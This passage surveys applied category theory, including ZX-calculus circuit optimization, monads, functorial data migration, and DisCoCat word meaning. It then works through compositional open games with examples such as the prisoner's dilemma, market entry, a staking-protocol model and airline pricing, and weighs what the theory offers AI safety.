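On machines without error correction, gates that act on two qubits matter more. Turning a simplified diagram back into a circuit can add many of these. Staudacher, Guggemos and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing 2-QuBit Gate Count for ZX-Calculus based Quantum Circuit Optimization*, give an example in which a single simplification step raises the number from 6 to 21. They added rules for avoiding such steps and compared average reductions on 24 standard circuits:

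| Method | Reduction in all gates | Reduction in two-qubit gates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ZX simplification | 3% | −22% (an increase) |
| PyZX or the similar tket, whichever did better | 14% | 9% |
| ZX method of Staudacher and colleagues | 23% | 16% |
| Nam and colleagues, without ZX | 27% | 19% |
| Nam and colleagues, then the new ZX method | 29% | 21% |

By itself, the new ZX method performs worse than the ordinary one, but running it after the ordinary method improves the result slightly. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward the new method because it uses the best of several variants for each circuit.

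More recent progress in reducing T gates has come largely from programs other than PyZX. On one nine-qubit circuit, PyZX left 40 T gates, while *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024) reports 33 for AlphaTensor-Quantum, a program trained by reinforcement learning, though it used 20 qubits. *Lower T-count with faster algorithms* (2024) speeds up TODD using tables of zeros and ones. For a table with n rows and m columns, it cuts the worst-case running time from order n³m⁵ to order n⁴m³, a factor of m²/n, or 2,000 for 20 rows and 200 columns. PyZX is still in use, though. *Reusability Report* (2025) notes that PyZX and TODD give their answer directly, whereas AlphaTensor-Quantum needs many training steps. *Bridge of Ψ's* (2026) runs PyZX in three configurations as a standard comparison.

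The ZX-calculus has a stronger claim as a tool for finding and proving results. Van de Wetering, Yeung and colleagues (2024) used it in *Optimal compilation of parametrised quantum circuits* to prove that the 2019 method finds the smallest possible number of parameters for circuits made of Clifford gates and phase gates whose phases will be chosen later. The proof assumes that each phase gate has its own parameter and that the new parameters depend on the old ones in a suitably simple way. If the circuits may also contain T gates, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

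de Beaudrap, Bian and Wang (2019), in *Techniques to Reduce π/4-Parity-Phase Circuits, Motivated by the ZX Calculus*, are unusually frank about what the theory did for them. They set new records for the T-count of some standard circuits, and say that readers need little knowledge of the ZX-calculus to understand or use their results. It had quickly shown them which operations to study and made these easy to reason about, which they call "the main things that one might reasonably ask of a good mathematical notation". If they had left this out, a reader would have had little reason to credit the ZX-calculus with more than the diagrams.

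### Monads in programming

A monad is a uniform way to chain steps that do more than return a value, such as steps that may fail or give a random result. If X is a type of value, M(X) is the type of results that such a step can have. An operation called pure turns a value into the result of a step that only returns that value. Another, called bind and written >>=, takes a result in M(X) and a function from X to M(Y) and gives a result in M(Y). These operations must obey laws such as t >>= pure = t, which means that adding pure as the last step changes nothing.

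To model failure, let M(X) contain the values of X and one extra result, "failed". Suppose one step takes a square root and fails on negative numbers, and the next takes a reciprocal and fails on zero. An input of 4 gives 2 and then 0.5. With an input of 0, the second step fails. With an input of −1, the first step fails, and bind returns "failed" without running the second. If M(X) instead contains probability distributions over X, bind is the rule used earlier to combine the fault detector with the controller. A programmer can therefore write one function that runs a list of steps, and use it for failure, randomness and much else.

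*What we talk about when we talk about monads* (2018) traces how programmers came to use monads. Moggi took monads from category theory to prove that programs are equivalent, and did not propose them as a way to write programs. Wadler then translated the definition into a functional language and was the first to use monads as programming tools. The translation ignores that a program may never finish, so a programmer's monad is not strictly a categorical one. Haskell uses a different form of the definition, which *Category Theory for Programming* (2022) calls a Kleisli triple and treats as equivalent to the usual one.

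Monads are a unifying definition that saves programmers work. Writing bind for failure alone would be easy without category theory, but noticing that the same pattern covers so many cases was harder. Downes (2024), in *ACT pedagogy and hype (cross post)*, makes the stronger claim that programmers can run Scala code in parallel with almost no extra effort only because of category theory. This is hard to establish, because programmers might have found the same pattern another way. But even Nicodemus, who criticizes much applied category theory in that discussion, counts programming languages among the fields where category theory has proved itself.

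### Moving data between databases

One can treat a database's plan, or schema, as a category and a filled-in database as a functor from it to the category of sets. In *Functorial Data Migration* (2010), David Spivak used this to turn every theorem about small categories into a theorem about databases. A functor from one schema to another then gives three ways to move data, which Wisnesky writes as Δ, Σ and Π in *Functorial Data Migration: From Theory to Practice* (2015).

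Suppose the old schema has two unconnected tables, Staff and Contractors, and the new one has a single table, People. F sends both old tables to People. If there are 3 staff and 2 contractors, Σ combines them into 5 rows, while Π pairs every staff member with every contractor, giving 6 rows. Δ goes the other way and copies the People table into both old tables. Category theory determines all three operations from F alone, so the programmer doesn't have to design each one. However, if Alice is in both old tables, Σ lists her twice unless the schema includes a way to identify her.

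The mathematics did not account for customers wanting to keep the names in their data. In the discussion that Downes began, Wisnesky recalls that the first time he ran Σ, it turned {Alice, Bob, Charlie} into {1, 2, 3}. The two sets are interchangeable in category theory because they have the same number of elements. Spivak had no way of knowing this was a problem, and Wisnesky says he needed a postdoctoral position with Spivak to explain it fully and work out the consequences.

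Category theory defines Σ, but the fast algorithm for computing it also came from outside the field. *Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (2022) reports that the fastest method its authors knew of was impractical for large databases. That method closely resembled "the chase", an existing database algorithm with efficient implementations, and they used the chase to compute Σ instead.

This work led to a company, Conexus, and a query language, CQL. Cook writes in *Category theory for data science* (2019) that CQL seems promising, though he had not looked very far into it. The theorems that guarantee what happens when data move to a new schema and back are a contribution. To show that CQL is a better tool, someone would have to give the same migration to teams using CQL and teams using ordinary database tools, then compare their time and errors.

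### Word meaning and neural language models

Many computer models represent the meaning of a word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) explains that this method doesn't extend naturally to phrases and sentences. *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) describes a categorical solution called DisCoCat. DisCoCat treats grammar and vector spaces as categories of the same kind, so that a sentence's grammatical structure determines how to combine the vectors of its words.

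In a simple version, "dog" is the vector (1, 0), "man" is (0, 1), and "bites" is a table of numbers with 0.9 for a dog biting a man, 0.1 for a man biting a dog, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by the subject on one side and the object on the other gives 0.9 for "dog bites man" and 0.1 for "man bites dog". If we added vectors for the three words instead, both sentences would get the same vector.

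Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, learned such tables from text and tested whether the model could identify the intended sense of an ambiguous verb. It matched its competitors on sentences with only a subject and a verb, and beat them on sentences that also had an object. At that point, DisCoCat seemed to do better because it followed grammatical structure.

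Neural networks soon provided much stronger competition. In *Categorical Vector Space Semantics for Lambek Calculus with a Relevant Modality* (2020), the best categorical model came second on a new test of ambiguous phrases, behind phrase vectors from the neural language model BERT. BERT had only 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and nobody had given it a grammar. DisCoCat is still a clear account of how grammar and word vectors could fit together, but that did not make it the best way to process language.

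### Is unification valuable in itself?

Defenders of unification say that a general definition lets people do once what they would otherwise have to repeat for each case. Baez's example is dividing an epidemic model by age. If the model has two states, susceptible and infected, dividing it into two age groups gives four. A general construction called a pullback does this for many kinds of model, so his team can write the code once. Abstraction can also help indirectly. In *How category theory is applied* (2019), Cook quotes Colin McLarty's remark that cohomology, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, makes hard problems easier to see by clearing away large numbers of trivial ones, though it doesn't solve the hard ones itself.

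Matteo Capucci, an applied category theorist, put the sceptics' case in the discussion that Nicodemus began, partly as devil's advocate. He said a better language should let people say something that is both new and interesting to people who use the old one. He thought that little applied category theory, his own included, clearly did both, and that it often solved problems specialists in the field didn't currently care about. Outsiders also have to learn so much that they may prefer a clumsy sentence in their own terms to pages of category theory. Morgan Rogers replied that anyone who wants to convince a sceptic must pass these tests.

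Experience since then gives the sceptics some support. Wolchover (2026), in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, reports that applied category theorists have had no success in climate science, partly because existing models work well enough without them. Amar Hadzihasanovic told her that when he and his colleagues offer people a better model, those people ask how long it will take. Baez's epidemic software has not yet spread among epidemiologists, although one of its developers teaches it to students. Baez says elsewhere that he needed ten years and collaborators from several fields before he could help people create useful software with category theory.

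Much of the disagreement is about who has to spend time learning the framework. Category theorists already know it, so each new application takes them little extra effort. If an engineering team needed a year to learn it and then saved a month on each model, they would have to build more than twelve models to save any time overall. Unification is therefore most useful to people who work with many kinds of system or can use software that hides the theory, and much less useful to a team with one system and a method that works.

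### What evidence a safety proposal would need

If a safety proposal offers a notation, the evidence that the notation helps should come from people using it. For example, researchers could give one group of engineers a design as a string diagram and another group the same design in their usual format, then count how many in each group notice that two supposedly independent detectors share a power supply. Redrawing a finished safety argument as a diagram shows that the notation can express the argument, but not that it helps.

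A unifying definition should cover several methods that engineers already use and also fit, without special adjustments, a method it was not designed for. It is a working tool if that generality saves engineers work, for example by letting them use the same code for every method. If they still have to do everything separately for each method, the definition only organizes what they know.

The best evidence that a theorem for transferring results is a working tool would be a new safety guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that a battery whose state changes smoothly never overheats, and a theorem extends this result to batteries with controllers that switch on and off. We should then ask whether a direct proof would have taken about as much work, and whether real controllers satisfy the theorem's conditions.

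Researchers should test a categorical program against the best existing verification tools on the same systems and specifications, comparing human time, computing time, the size of system each tool can handle, and the strength of the guarantee. They should also try replacing the categorical parts with ordinary code to see whether those parts account for the program's success. Like the ZX method, the program may perform worse than the best alternative on its own, yet the two together may outperform that alternative. Quantum researchers could discover this about the ZX method because they shared a set of standard circuits, and AI safety researchers would need a similar collection of world models and specifications.

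## Open games: how games are built from parts

Game theory is a demanding test of compositionality, because a player's best move usually depends on what the other players do. A game consists of some players, the strategies each can choose, and a payoff for every player under each combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

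| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives them 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

We can't treat a group of players who each maximize their own payoff as one larger player who does the same. For example, a single agent who controlled both players in a prisoner's dilemma would make them cooperate. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) saw no reason in advance to expect that the equilibria of a large game could be defined from those of its components. *Compositional Game Theory* introduced a new kind of component to solve this problem, the open game, which is a piece of a game with inputs, outputs and a rule for how its players would respond in any surroundings.

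### The definition

An open game G from (X, S) to (Y, R), where X, S, Y and R are sets, has four components:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each of which gives a strategy to every player inside G
- a play function P, which takes a profile σ and an input x from X, and gives an output P(σ, x) in Y
- a coplay function C, which takes σ, x and a payoff r from R, and gives a value C(σ, x, r) in S
- a best-response function B, which takes a context and gives a set of pairs (σ, σ′), where σ′ is a best response to σ in that context

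*Compositional Economic Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2019), the slides of a talk by the computer scientist Neil Ghani, illustrates the four sets with a bet. For the bookmaker, x is the bet a customer has placed and y is the bookmaker's response. After the event, the bookmaker receives r from the outside world and sends s, the winnings, back to the customer. We need the coplay function to describe how later players produce the payoffs of earlier ones.

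For a fixed strategy profile σ, the play and coplay functions form a lens. An open game is therefore a family of lenses, one for each strategy profile, together with a best-response function.

A context for G is a pair (x, k). The history x is the input G has received. The continuation k is a function from Y to R that gives the payoff for each possible output. *The game semantics of game theory* (2019) describes a context as a compressed representation of a situation in which people can play the open game. Many other players may move after those in G, but G's context includes them only through their effect on k. A profile σ is an equilibrium of G in a context if it is a best response to itself in that context.

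### Decisions and selection functions

The definition puts no conditions on the four components, so in practice people build open games from a few simple kinds. The only simple kind that involves a choice is the decision, which goes from (X, 1) to (Y, ℝ). It models one player who sees an element of X, chooses an element of Y and wants the largest possible number. The symbol 1 stands for a set with a single element, which means that the player passes nothing back. A strategy is a function σ from X to Y, and the play function applies it. In the context (x, k), σ′ is a best response if

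k(σ′(x)) ≥ k(y) for every y in Y.

The earlier strategy σ does not appear, because there is nobody else in the decision for σ′ to respond to.

This condition uses argmax, which takes a payoff function and returns the choices that maximize it. Argmax is one example of a selection function, a rule that takes a payoff function and returns a set of acceptable choices. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had already developed a theory of games based on selection functions, and Ghani and colleagues drew on it. A decision can use any selection function in place of argmax, so open games can also describe players who don't maximize a number.

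Other simple open games involve no choice. Some apply a function to a value travelling forward or backward. Another, called a counit, takes a value that has travelled forward and sends it back as a payoff. In a string diagram, a counit is a wire that bends from forward to backward. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains the backward wires as counterfactual reasoning, in which players work out what would follow from each move. No wire bends the other way, because players can act on predictions of future results but can't receive those results early.

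### Playing in parallel

If players in G and H move at the same time, we combine the two as G ⊗ H. A strategy profile for G ⊗ H is a pair (σ, τ), and the play and coplay functions work separately on the two halves. The interaction is all in the best-response rule. In a context with histories x₁ and x₂ and continuation k, the pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if

(σ, σ′) ∈ B_G(x₁, k₁) and (τ, τ′) ∈ B_H(x₂, k₂),

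where

- k₁(y₁) is the first part of k(y₁, P_H(τ, x₂))
- k₂(y₂) is the second part of k(P_G(σ, x₁), y₂).

So to find G's context, we hold H's strategy fixed at τ and see how the payoff to G varies with G's output. We find H's context in the same way, with σ fixed.

The prisoner's dilemma consists of two decisions from (1, 1) to ({C, D}, ℝ) combined in parallel, where C means cooperate and D means defect. The continuation is the payoff table. If the second player's strategy is C, the first player's context has k₁(C) = 3 and k₁(D) = 5. If it is D, the context has k₁(C) = 0 and k₁(D) = 1. Argmax gives D in both cases, and the table is symmetric, so the second player's best response is also always D. (D, D) is therefore the best response to all four strategy profiles, including itself, which makes it the only equilibrium.

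Now suppose a court imposes a 3-unit fine on anyone who defects. The open game is the same two decisions in parallel, but the continuation has changed. Against a cooperator, the first player now gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Against a defector, the payoffs are 0 and −2. Both players therefore cooperate, and (C, C) is the only equilibrium.

We can also keep the connections and change what the players want. In one of Ghani and colleagues' examples, the outcome for each player is the other player's choice. A selection function called "fix" accepts a choice if it equals the outcome, and "anti-fix" accepts a choice if it differs. If both players use fix, each wants to match the other, and every matching pair of choices is an equilibrium. If one uses fix and the other anti-fix, the game is equivalent to matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ,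 so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium.

Ghani and colleagues prove that the parallel rule is correct for any number of players. If we combine one decision for each player and no player randomizes, the equilibria in the context k are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game with payoffs k.

### Playing in sequence

Suppose G goes from (X, S) to (Y, R) and H goes from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). Then G ; H, "first G, then H", goes from (X, S) to (Z, Q). Its strategy profiles are again pairs (σ, τ), and its play and coplay functions follow the rule for composing lenses:

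- P((σ, τ), x) = P_H(τ, P_G(σ, x))
- C((σ, τ), x, q) = C_G(σ, x, C_H(τ, P_G(σ, x), q))

In the context (x, k), the pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if

(σ, σ′) ∈ B_G(x, k′) and (τ, τ′) ∈ B_H(P_G(σ, x), k),

where k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

The players in H face the original continuation k, but their history is whatever G produces under σ. The players in G have the original history and a new continuation k′. To compute k′ for a possible output y, we run H on y with strategy τ, apply k to H's output to get the payoff, and use H's coplay function to compute the value returned to G.

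Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market where another company, the incumbent, already sells. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either fight, perhaps by cutting prices, which gives each company −1, or accommodate the entrant, which gives each company 1.

The first open game is the entrant's decision, from (1, 1) to ({out, in}, ℝ). In the second, the incumbent sees this move and responds, and the output is both moves. When the two payoffs come back, the incumbent keeps its own and passes the entrant's back. The formula gives k′(out) = 0 for either incumbent strategy, while k′(in) is −1 if the strategy is to fight entry and 1 if it is to accommodate.

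Strictly, the incumbent's strategy also has to include a response to "out", which makes eight profiles in all. This response affects nobody's payoff, so we can ignore it and check four cases:

| Entrant | Incumbent's response to entry | Payoffs | Would the entrant change? | Would the incumbent change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Accommodate | 1, 1 | No, staying out gives 0 | No, fighting gives −1 |
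| In | Fight | −1, −1 | Yes, staying out gives 0 | Yes, accommodating gives 1 |
| Out | Accommodate | 0, 2 | Yes, entering gives 1 | No, it gets 2 either way |
| Out | Fight | 0, 2 | No, entering gives −1 | No, it gets 2 either way |

The original definition therefore gives two equilibria, the first row and the last. The last depends on an empty threat. The entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight, but an incumbent that faced entry would lose 2 by fighting instead of accommodating. The formula doesn't rule out this equilibrium because it checks the incumbent's strategy only at P_G(σ, x), the point that play reaches, and play never reaches the fight if the entrant stays out.

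### Ruling out empty threats

Game theorists usually exclude empty threats by requiring subgame-perfect equilibrium. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the entry game, only "enter and accommodate" qualifies.

Adding subgame-perfect equilibrium to open games took several attempts. In his 2016 thesis, Jules Hedges changed the rule for sequential composition, but the new rule did not form a monoidal category with the parallel rule, so string diagrams no longer had a reliable meaning. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) keeps the original sequential rule and adds an operator that changes a game's equilibrium condition from Nash to subgame-perfect.

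In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges (2017) solved the problem by defining morphisms, which are structure-preserving maps from one open game to another. This leaves the game and the composition rules unchanged. The maps from the trivial game into G correspond to what he calls states of G. A state is a strategy profile together with a continuation k, where the profile is an equilibrium for k under every possible history.

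In the entry game, the history of the incumbent's part can be "in" or "out", and a state must be an equilibrium for both. Fighting is not an equilibrium when the history is "in", so the incumbent must accommodate. With that strategy fixed, the entrant's continuation has k′(out) = 0 and k′(in) = 1, so the only state of the entrant's part is to enter. Together these states give the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

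"Stay out and fight" is still a state of the whole game, because the whole game has only one possible history, but we can't obtain this state by combining states of the two parts. Hedges proves that the states of the whole game are its Nash equilibria, and that those we can obtain by combining states of the parts are its subgame-perfect equilibria. The proof covers all finite games in which players move in turn, each sees every earlier move, and the available choices don't depend on earlier moves.

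This generalizes backward induction, the standard method of solving the last stage first and working back. Selection functions have their own version of backward induction, but *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) shows that it doesn't always find subgame-perfect equilibria when selection functions can accept several choices.

Hedges's morphisms also give a way to join two games so that earlier moves determine which one the players play. This avoids the meaningless response to "out". His version of the entry game ends if the entrant stays out. If it enters, the two companies decide at the same time whether to fight or accommodate. He finds one subgame-perfect equilibrium and two other Nash equilibria in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight.

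There are several reasonable ways to define maps between open games, and Hedges doubts that any one of them is best for every purpose. His maps are useful for subgame-perfect equilibria, but those in *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* work better for infinitely repeated games. Choosing maps is also difficult for ordinary games. *Category of strategic games and presheaf corresponding to solution concepts* (2026) discusses an earlier failed attempt to turn Nash equilibrium into a functor, and finds that its own construction works only if the maps between games respect players' preferences in a particular way.

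### What composes and what does not

Best responses compose when they are defined relative to a context. If we know the play and coplay functions of G and H, as well as B_G and B_H for every context, the formulas give the best responses of G ⊗ H and G ; H in every context. We don't need to know anything else about the players inside G and H.

Equilibria of isolated parts do not compose, because a part has no equilibrium without a context. One prisoner's decision alone is a choice between C and D with no payoffs, so neither is better. Knowing what the player does in one context isn't enough either, because a player who defects under the original payoffs cooperates once there is a fine. Like the pass-or-fail test for heaters in the first section, "this player defects" records too little about the part.

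Hedges describes a special case in which equilibria found separately can be combined in parallel. The payoffs must split, meaning that the first player's payoff depends only on the first player's move and the second's only on the second's. The players then face two separate problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the first player 3 or 0 depending on the other player's move, so the payoffs don't split. Hedges therefore has to find the equilibrium of a simultaneous stage as a single unit before combining it with earlier stages.

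The composition formulas also do not find equilibria. They only let us check a profile we already have, because we need τ to compute k₁ and σ to compute k₂. We could easily try all four profiles in the prisoner's dilemma, but a game with 20 players and two moves each has more than a million. Ghani and colleagues hoped that algorithms could use the way a game is built from parts to solve it faster. They noted that known results on how hard equilibria are to compute usually concern games given as a single block.

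### Chance and hidden information

In the original theory, players can't randomize, nothing happens by chance, and everyone knows the payoffs. These limits leave out most economic situations. In matching pennies, for example, players can reach an equilibrium only by randomizing. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019), in *Bayesian open games*, removed all three limits at once, but had to change the definition of an open game more than they expected.

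Simply letting the play and coplay functions have random results fails because the rule for composing lenses uses the first play function twice, once to send a value forward and once to work out what comes back. Suppose a player tosses a coin to choose between two suppliers. If the forward and backward calculations use separate tosses, the player may choose the first supplier and receive the payoff for choosing the second. Bolt and colleagues point out that the proof of the category laws works only if the forward functions are deterministic.

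They solved this with a more general kind of lens that Mitchell Riley had developed. Write D(Y) for the set of probability distributions on Y. The new lens has a set A, which serves as a memory, and two functions:

- forward, from X to D(A × Y)
- backward, from A × R to D(S)

The forward function records the result of the toss in A, and the backward function reads it from there. Two lenses count as the same if they differ only in how they encode the result in A.

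Contexts need a similar change. A Bayesian context has a set Θ of things that the player can't see, a joint probability distribution on Θ × X, and a function from Θ × Y to D(R). Bolt and colleagues show why with two coins that have the same bias. Each lands on one side 75% of the time, and both sides are equally likely to be the favoured one. A player sees one coin land and has to guess how the other, hidden coin has landed. The joint probabilities are:

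| | Hidden coin shows heads | Hidden coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player's coin shows heads | 5/16 | 3/16 |
| Player's coin shows tails | 3/16 | 5/16 |

If the player's coin shows heads, the hidden coin also shows heads with probability 5/8, so the player should guess heads. If the context contained only each coin's separate probability of heads, which is 1/2, the player would have no reason to prefer either guess. The set Θ preserves the correlation between the two coins.

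With these changes, open games can represent Bayesian games. In these games, each player has private information, such as how much an auction item is worth to them, and all players start with the same beliefs about what the others may know.

### Strategies as parameters

The usual definition of an open game has a separate lens for every strategy profile. In 2022, Matteo Capucci, Bruno Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel proposed using a single lens with an extra input for the strategy, called a parameter. Selection functions then determine which parameters are acceptable. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, says this deepens the relationship between open games and lenses. It also shows what games have in common with machine learning, where a training procedure looks for a parameter that makes a loss small.

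In this arrangement, the lens describes who moves when and who receives what, and the selection functions describe what the players want. Selection functions have their own parallel product, which follows the same rule as parallel open games. Ghani sums up the result as

Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax.

The definition of Nash equilibrium for two players follows from the definition of a best choice for one. Sequential play is harder to describe with selection functions alone, because someone has to supply the first player's payoff function from outside. In an open game, the first player's payoffs come from what the later players do.

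### Approximate equilibria

Exact equilibria can be too hard to compute, and they may mean little if the payoffs are only estimates. The usual approach accepts a strategy whose payoff is within some ε of the best. Ghani instead accepts a strategy if it is exactly optimal for some payoff function that differs from the real one by at most ε everywhere. This turns any open game G into a new open game, T_ε G, with the same strategies and moves but more equilibria.

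In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating against a cooperator gives 3, and defecting gives 5. If ε = 1, we can raise the 3 to 4 and lower the 5 to 4, which makes cooperating optimal. We can do this for both players at once, so (C, C) is an approximate equilibrium. If ε = 0.5, (C, C) is no longer an approximate equilibrium. (C, D) is one, because the first player's payoffs against a defector are 0 and 1, and we can move both to 0.5. Any choice that Ghani's rule accepts for ε has a payoff within 2ε of the best. Conversely, if there are finitely many choices, the rule accepts every choice whose payoff is within ε of the best.

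For games in parallel, Ghani proves that

T_ε(G ⊗ H) = T_ε G ⊗ T_ε H

if we can always tell whether two moves are the same, as we can when there are finitely many. We can then find the approximate equilibria of the whole by approximating each part. He had not expected the two sides to be equal.

For games in sequence, he proves only that every approximate equilibrium of G ; H is also an equilibrium of T_ε G ; T_ε H. Even this result requires that coplay functions never magnify differences in payoff, because otherwise a small error in a late stage could become a large error in an earlier one.

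Ghani thinks the converse probably can't be proved, and a small example shows that it can fail. Suppose a broker pays a client 1 for choosing option a and 0.8 for option b, whatever the market does afterwards. If ε = 0.1, b is an approximate equilibrium for the client's part, because changing each payment by 0.1 makes both 0.9. In the combined game, however, we can only change the payoffs that come from the market. These don't affect the client, so b is not an approximate equilibrium of the whole. Combining the approximations of the parts can therefore produce false equilibria, but it never misses a real one. Safety arguments need any error to be in this cautious direction, as discussed in the first section.

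Ghani also defines a distance between games. If we replace one of two parallel components with another at distance ε, the new combined game is at most ε from the original. When components are composed in sequence, the distance can grow. Ghani says this growth is bounded but does not give the proof, and had not yet tried the method in software.

### What the categorical laws add

All the calculations in the two worked games used ordinary sets and functions. Ghani made the same point in his 2019 talk, on the slide that completes the definition of parallel composition: "Still no category theory, but maybe no need either!" The remark partly set up his complaint, a few slides later, that he couldn't tell whether these definitions were the right ones and that they were too unwieldy for proving simple facts such as associativity.

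Associativity is the grouping law for categories, which here requires (G ; H) ; K and G ; (H ; K) to be the same game. If they weren't, a company's best strategy might depend on which two stages the modeller joined first. To check this with the original formulas, one has to expand several layers of play and coplay functions. With lenses, the check is very short. We can treat the history x and the continuation k as lenses too, at the two ends of the chain. If the three games have strategies σ, τ and μ, their contexts are:

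- for G, the history x and the continuation τ ; μ ; k
- for H, the history x ; σ and the continuation μ ; k
- for K, the history x ; σ ; τ and the continuation k

Both groupings give this list, because composing lenses is associative. The strategy sets differ slightly, since one grouping gives ((σ, τ), μ) and the other gives (σ, (τ, μ)). Ghani and colleagues therefore count two games as equal if relabelling the strategies turns one into the other. Oddly, this makes the prisoner's dilemma equal to a game in which one person picks the largest number from 1 to 4, because each has four strategy profiles, one of which is always the best response. Ghani and colleagues note that a more elaborate kind of category avoids this.

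Category theory influenced the design of open games, but Ghani went too far when he said late in the talk that compositional game theory was "impossible without category theory". Ghani and his coauthors had been aiming for a monoidal category from the start. However, they had already developed open games when Jeremy Gibbons pointed out the connection with lenses, and someone with enough patience could prove associativity from the original formulas.

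The failed definitions are better evidence that the laws are useful. Hedges's first rule for subgame-perfect equilibrium and the first attempt at random play both look reasonable, and someone who tried them only on two-stage games might not have noticed a problem. Checking them against the laws showed that they would not work in general. For random play, category theory also provided the fix, because Riley had already developed the new lenses for other purposes. Bolt and colleagues describe this solution as "far from obvious".

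The laws do not make the games easier to analyse. Hedges accepts as reasonable the complaint that a string diagram contains no information about a game's equilibria, which still have to be calculated. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021) concedes that classical game theory, broadly understood, has no formal limitation that the compositional version overcomes, and calls the new theory "a representational advance". Even a small change to the definition of an open game also used to mean redeveloping everything from scratch, according to *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2021), which offers a general method for proving that the new version still forms a monoidal category.

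The laws are useful in practice mainly because they let any open games with matching inputs and outputs combine into another open game, however they are grouped. Programmers can therefore write each piece once and use software such as the Open Game Engine to join the pieces and check proposed equilibria.

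## What open games have been used for, and what they offer AI safety

The Open Game Engine is an open-source extension of the programming language Haskell for writing open games as code. Two organisations that Hedges co-founded do much of the work with it: the CyberCat Institute, a research nonprofit, and 20squares, a startup that models economic incentives on blockchains.

The user writes each part of a game as a block of code that states what information comes in, what a player or function does with it, what goes out and what payoff comes back. The user then supplies a strategy for every player and a context for the whole game, and the engine checks whether any player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. *Composing games into complex institutions* models farmers who share an irrigation system. If nobody monitors them, the engine finds that all of them flooding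 their fields is a Nash equilibrium, regardless of what the farmers downstream need.

Although in theory the engine only has to answer yes or no, it returns a record for each decision, according to the CyberCat Institute's June 2025 post *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine*. Each record gives the player's move and payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and couldn't see. If both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above, for example, the records would show that each player gets 3 and could get 5 by defecting.

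### Checking a staking protocol

CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022) analyses a simplified version of the system that the Ethereum blockchain uses to agree on its records. A blockchain stores transactions in blocks, each building on an earlier one. In every episode of the model, a proposer can add a block, and two validators then vote for the block they think should be the end of the chain. One episode later, the proposer and the validators each receive a payoff of 2 if their choices lie on the path with the most votes.

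Payments depend on the next episode, but with open games the analysts could model a single episode and put the later payments into its continuation. They started with a chain that had no competing branches and gave everyone an honest strategy. Using the engine, they found that nobody could gain by deviating.

They then tested an attack that other researchers had already described. A dishonest proposer withholds a block until the next proposer, who is honest, has added one. The validators now see two new blocks without votes, the honest block 4 and the attacker's late block 5. Both validators voting for block 4 is an equilibrium, but so is both voting for block 5, because a validator who switched alone would not be rewarded. So the payments give a validator no reason to reject the attacker's block if the other validator is going to accept it.

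The analysts also had the validators choose at random, which was not an equilibrium according to the engine. Their explanation, that the two votes might contradict each other, is incomplete. Suppose a validator gets 2 if the votes match and 0 if they differ. If the other validator tosses a fair coin, either vote has an expected payoff of 1, so the first validator gains nothing by switching. The payoffs or the odds in the model must therefore favour one of the blocks.

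Composition saved some programming. The analysts wrote the validator once and used it for both players, and they can change a validator's payment in one place. To model the attack, they added an input to the episode, the late block, and a step that merges it into the chain. But any program with well-separated functions has similar advantages, and the analysts didn't measure how much time they saved.

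The model also leaves out the attacker's decision. Open games represent who moves before whom and what each player sees, but not the passage of time, so the analysts inserted the late block by hand. The result shows how validators might respond to a delay but not whether the proposer would profit from causing one. The analysts acknowledge this difficulty and note that it also arises with standard game trees.

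*Using Open Games to Model Real-Life Financial Services* (Bacha, Genovese and Zahn, 2023) also describes using the engine, in this case to find the market conditions in which people have an incentive to use a particular financial product. 20squares' *Credible Commitments via Open Games* proposes studying players who can bind themselves to a strategy in advance. Such commitments can lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but players may then bribe whoever decides the order in which commitments count.

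### From checking equilibria to learning prices

The 2025 post describes a six-month pilot project with a major airline, in which the institute turned the engine into a system that learns how to set ticket prices. An airline's best price today depends on what it could earn by selling the seat later. Suppose that it has one seat left and two days to sell it. On either day, a price of 100 sells the seat with probability 0.5, and a price of 150 sells it with probability 0.3. On the last day, the expected revenues are 50 and 45, so 100 is the better price. On the day before, an unsold seat is still worth 50:

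- price 100: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75
- price 150: 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 50 = 80

The airline should therefore ask 150 first and 100 on the last day. This general method of passing values back from later stages to earlier ones is called dynamic programming. The engine already had to do this to check equilibria, because an open game's coplay function passes payoffs back from later players.

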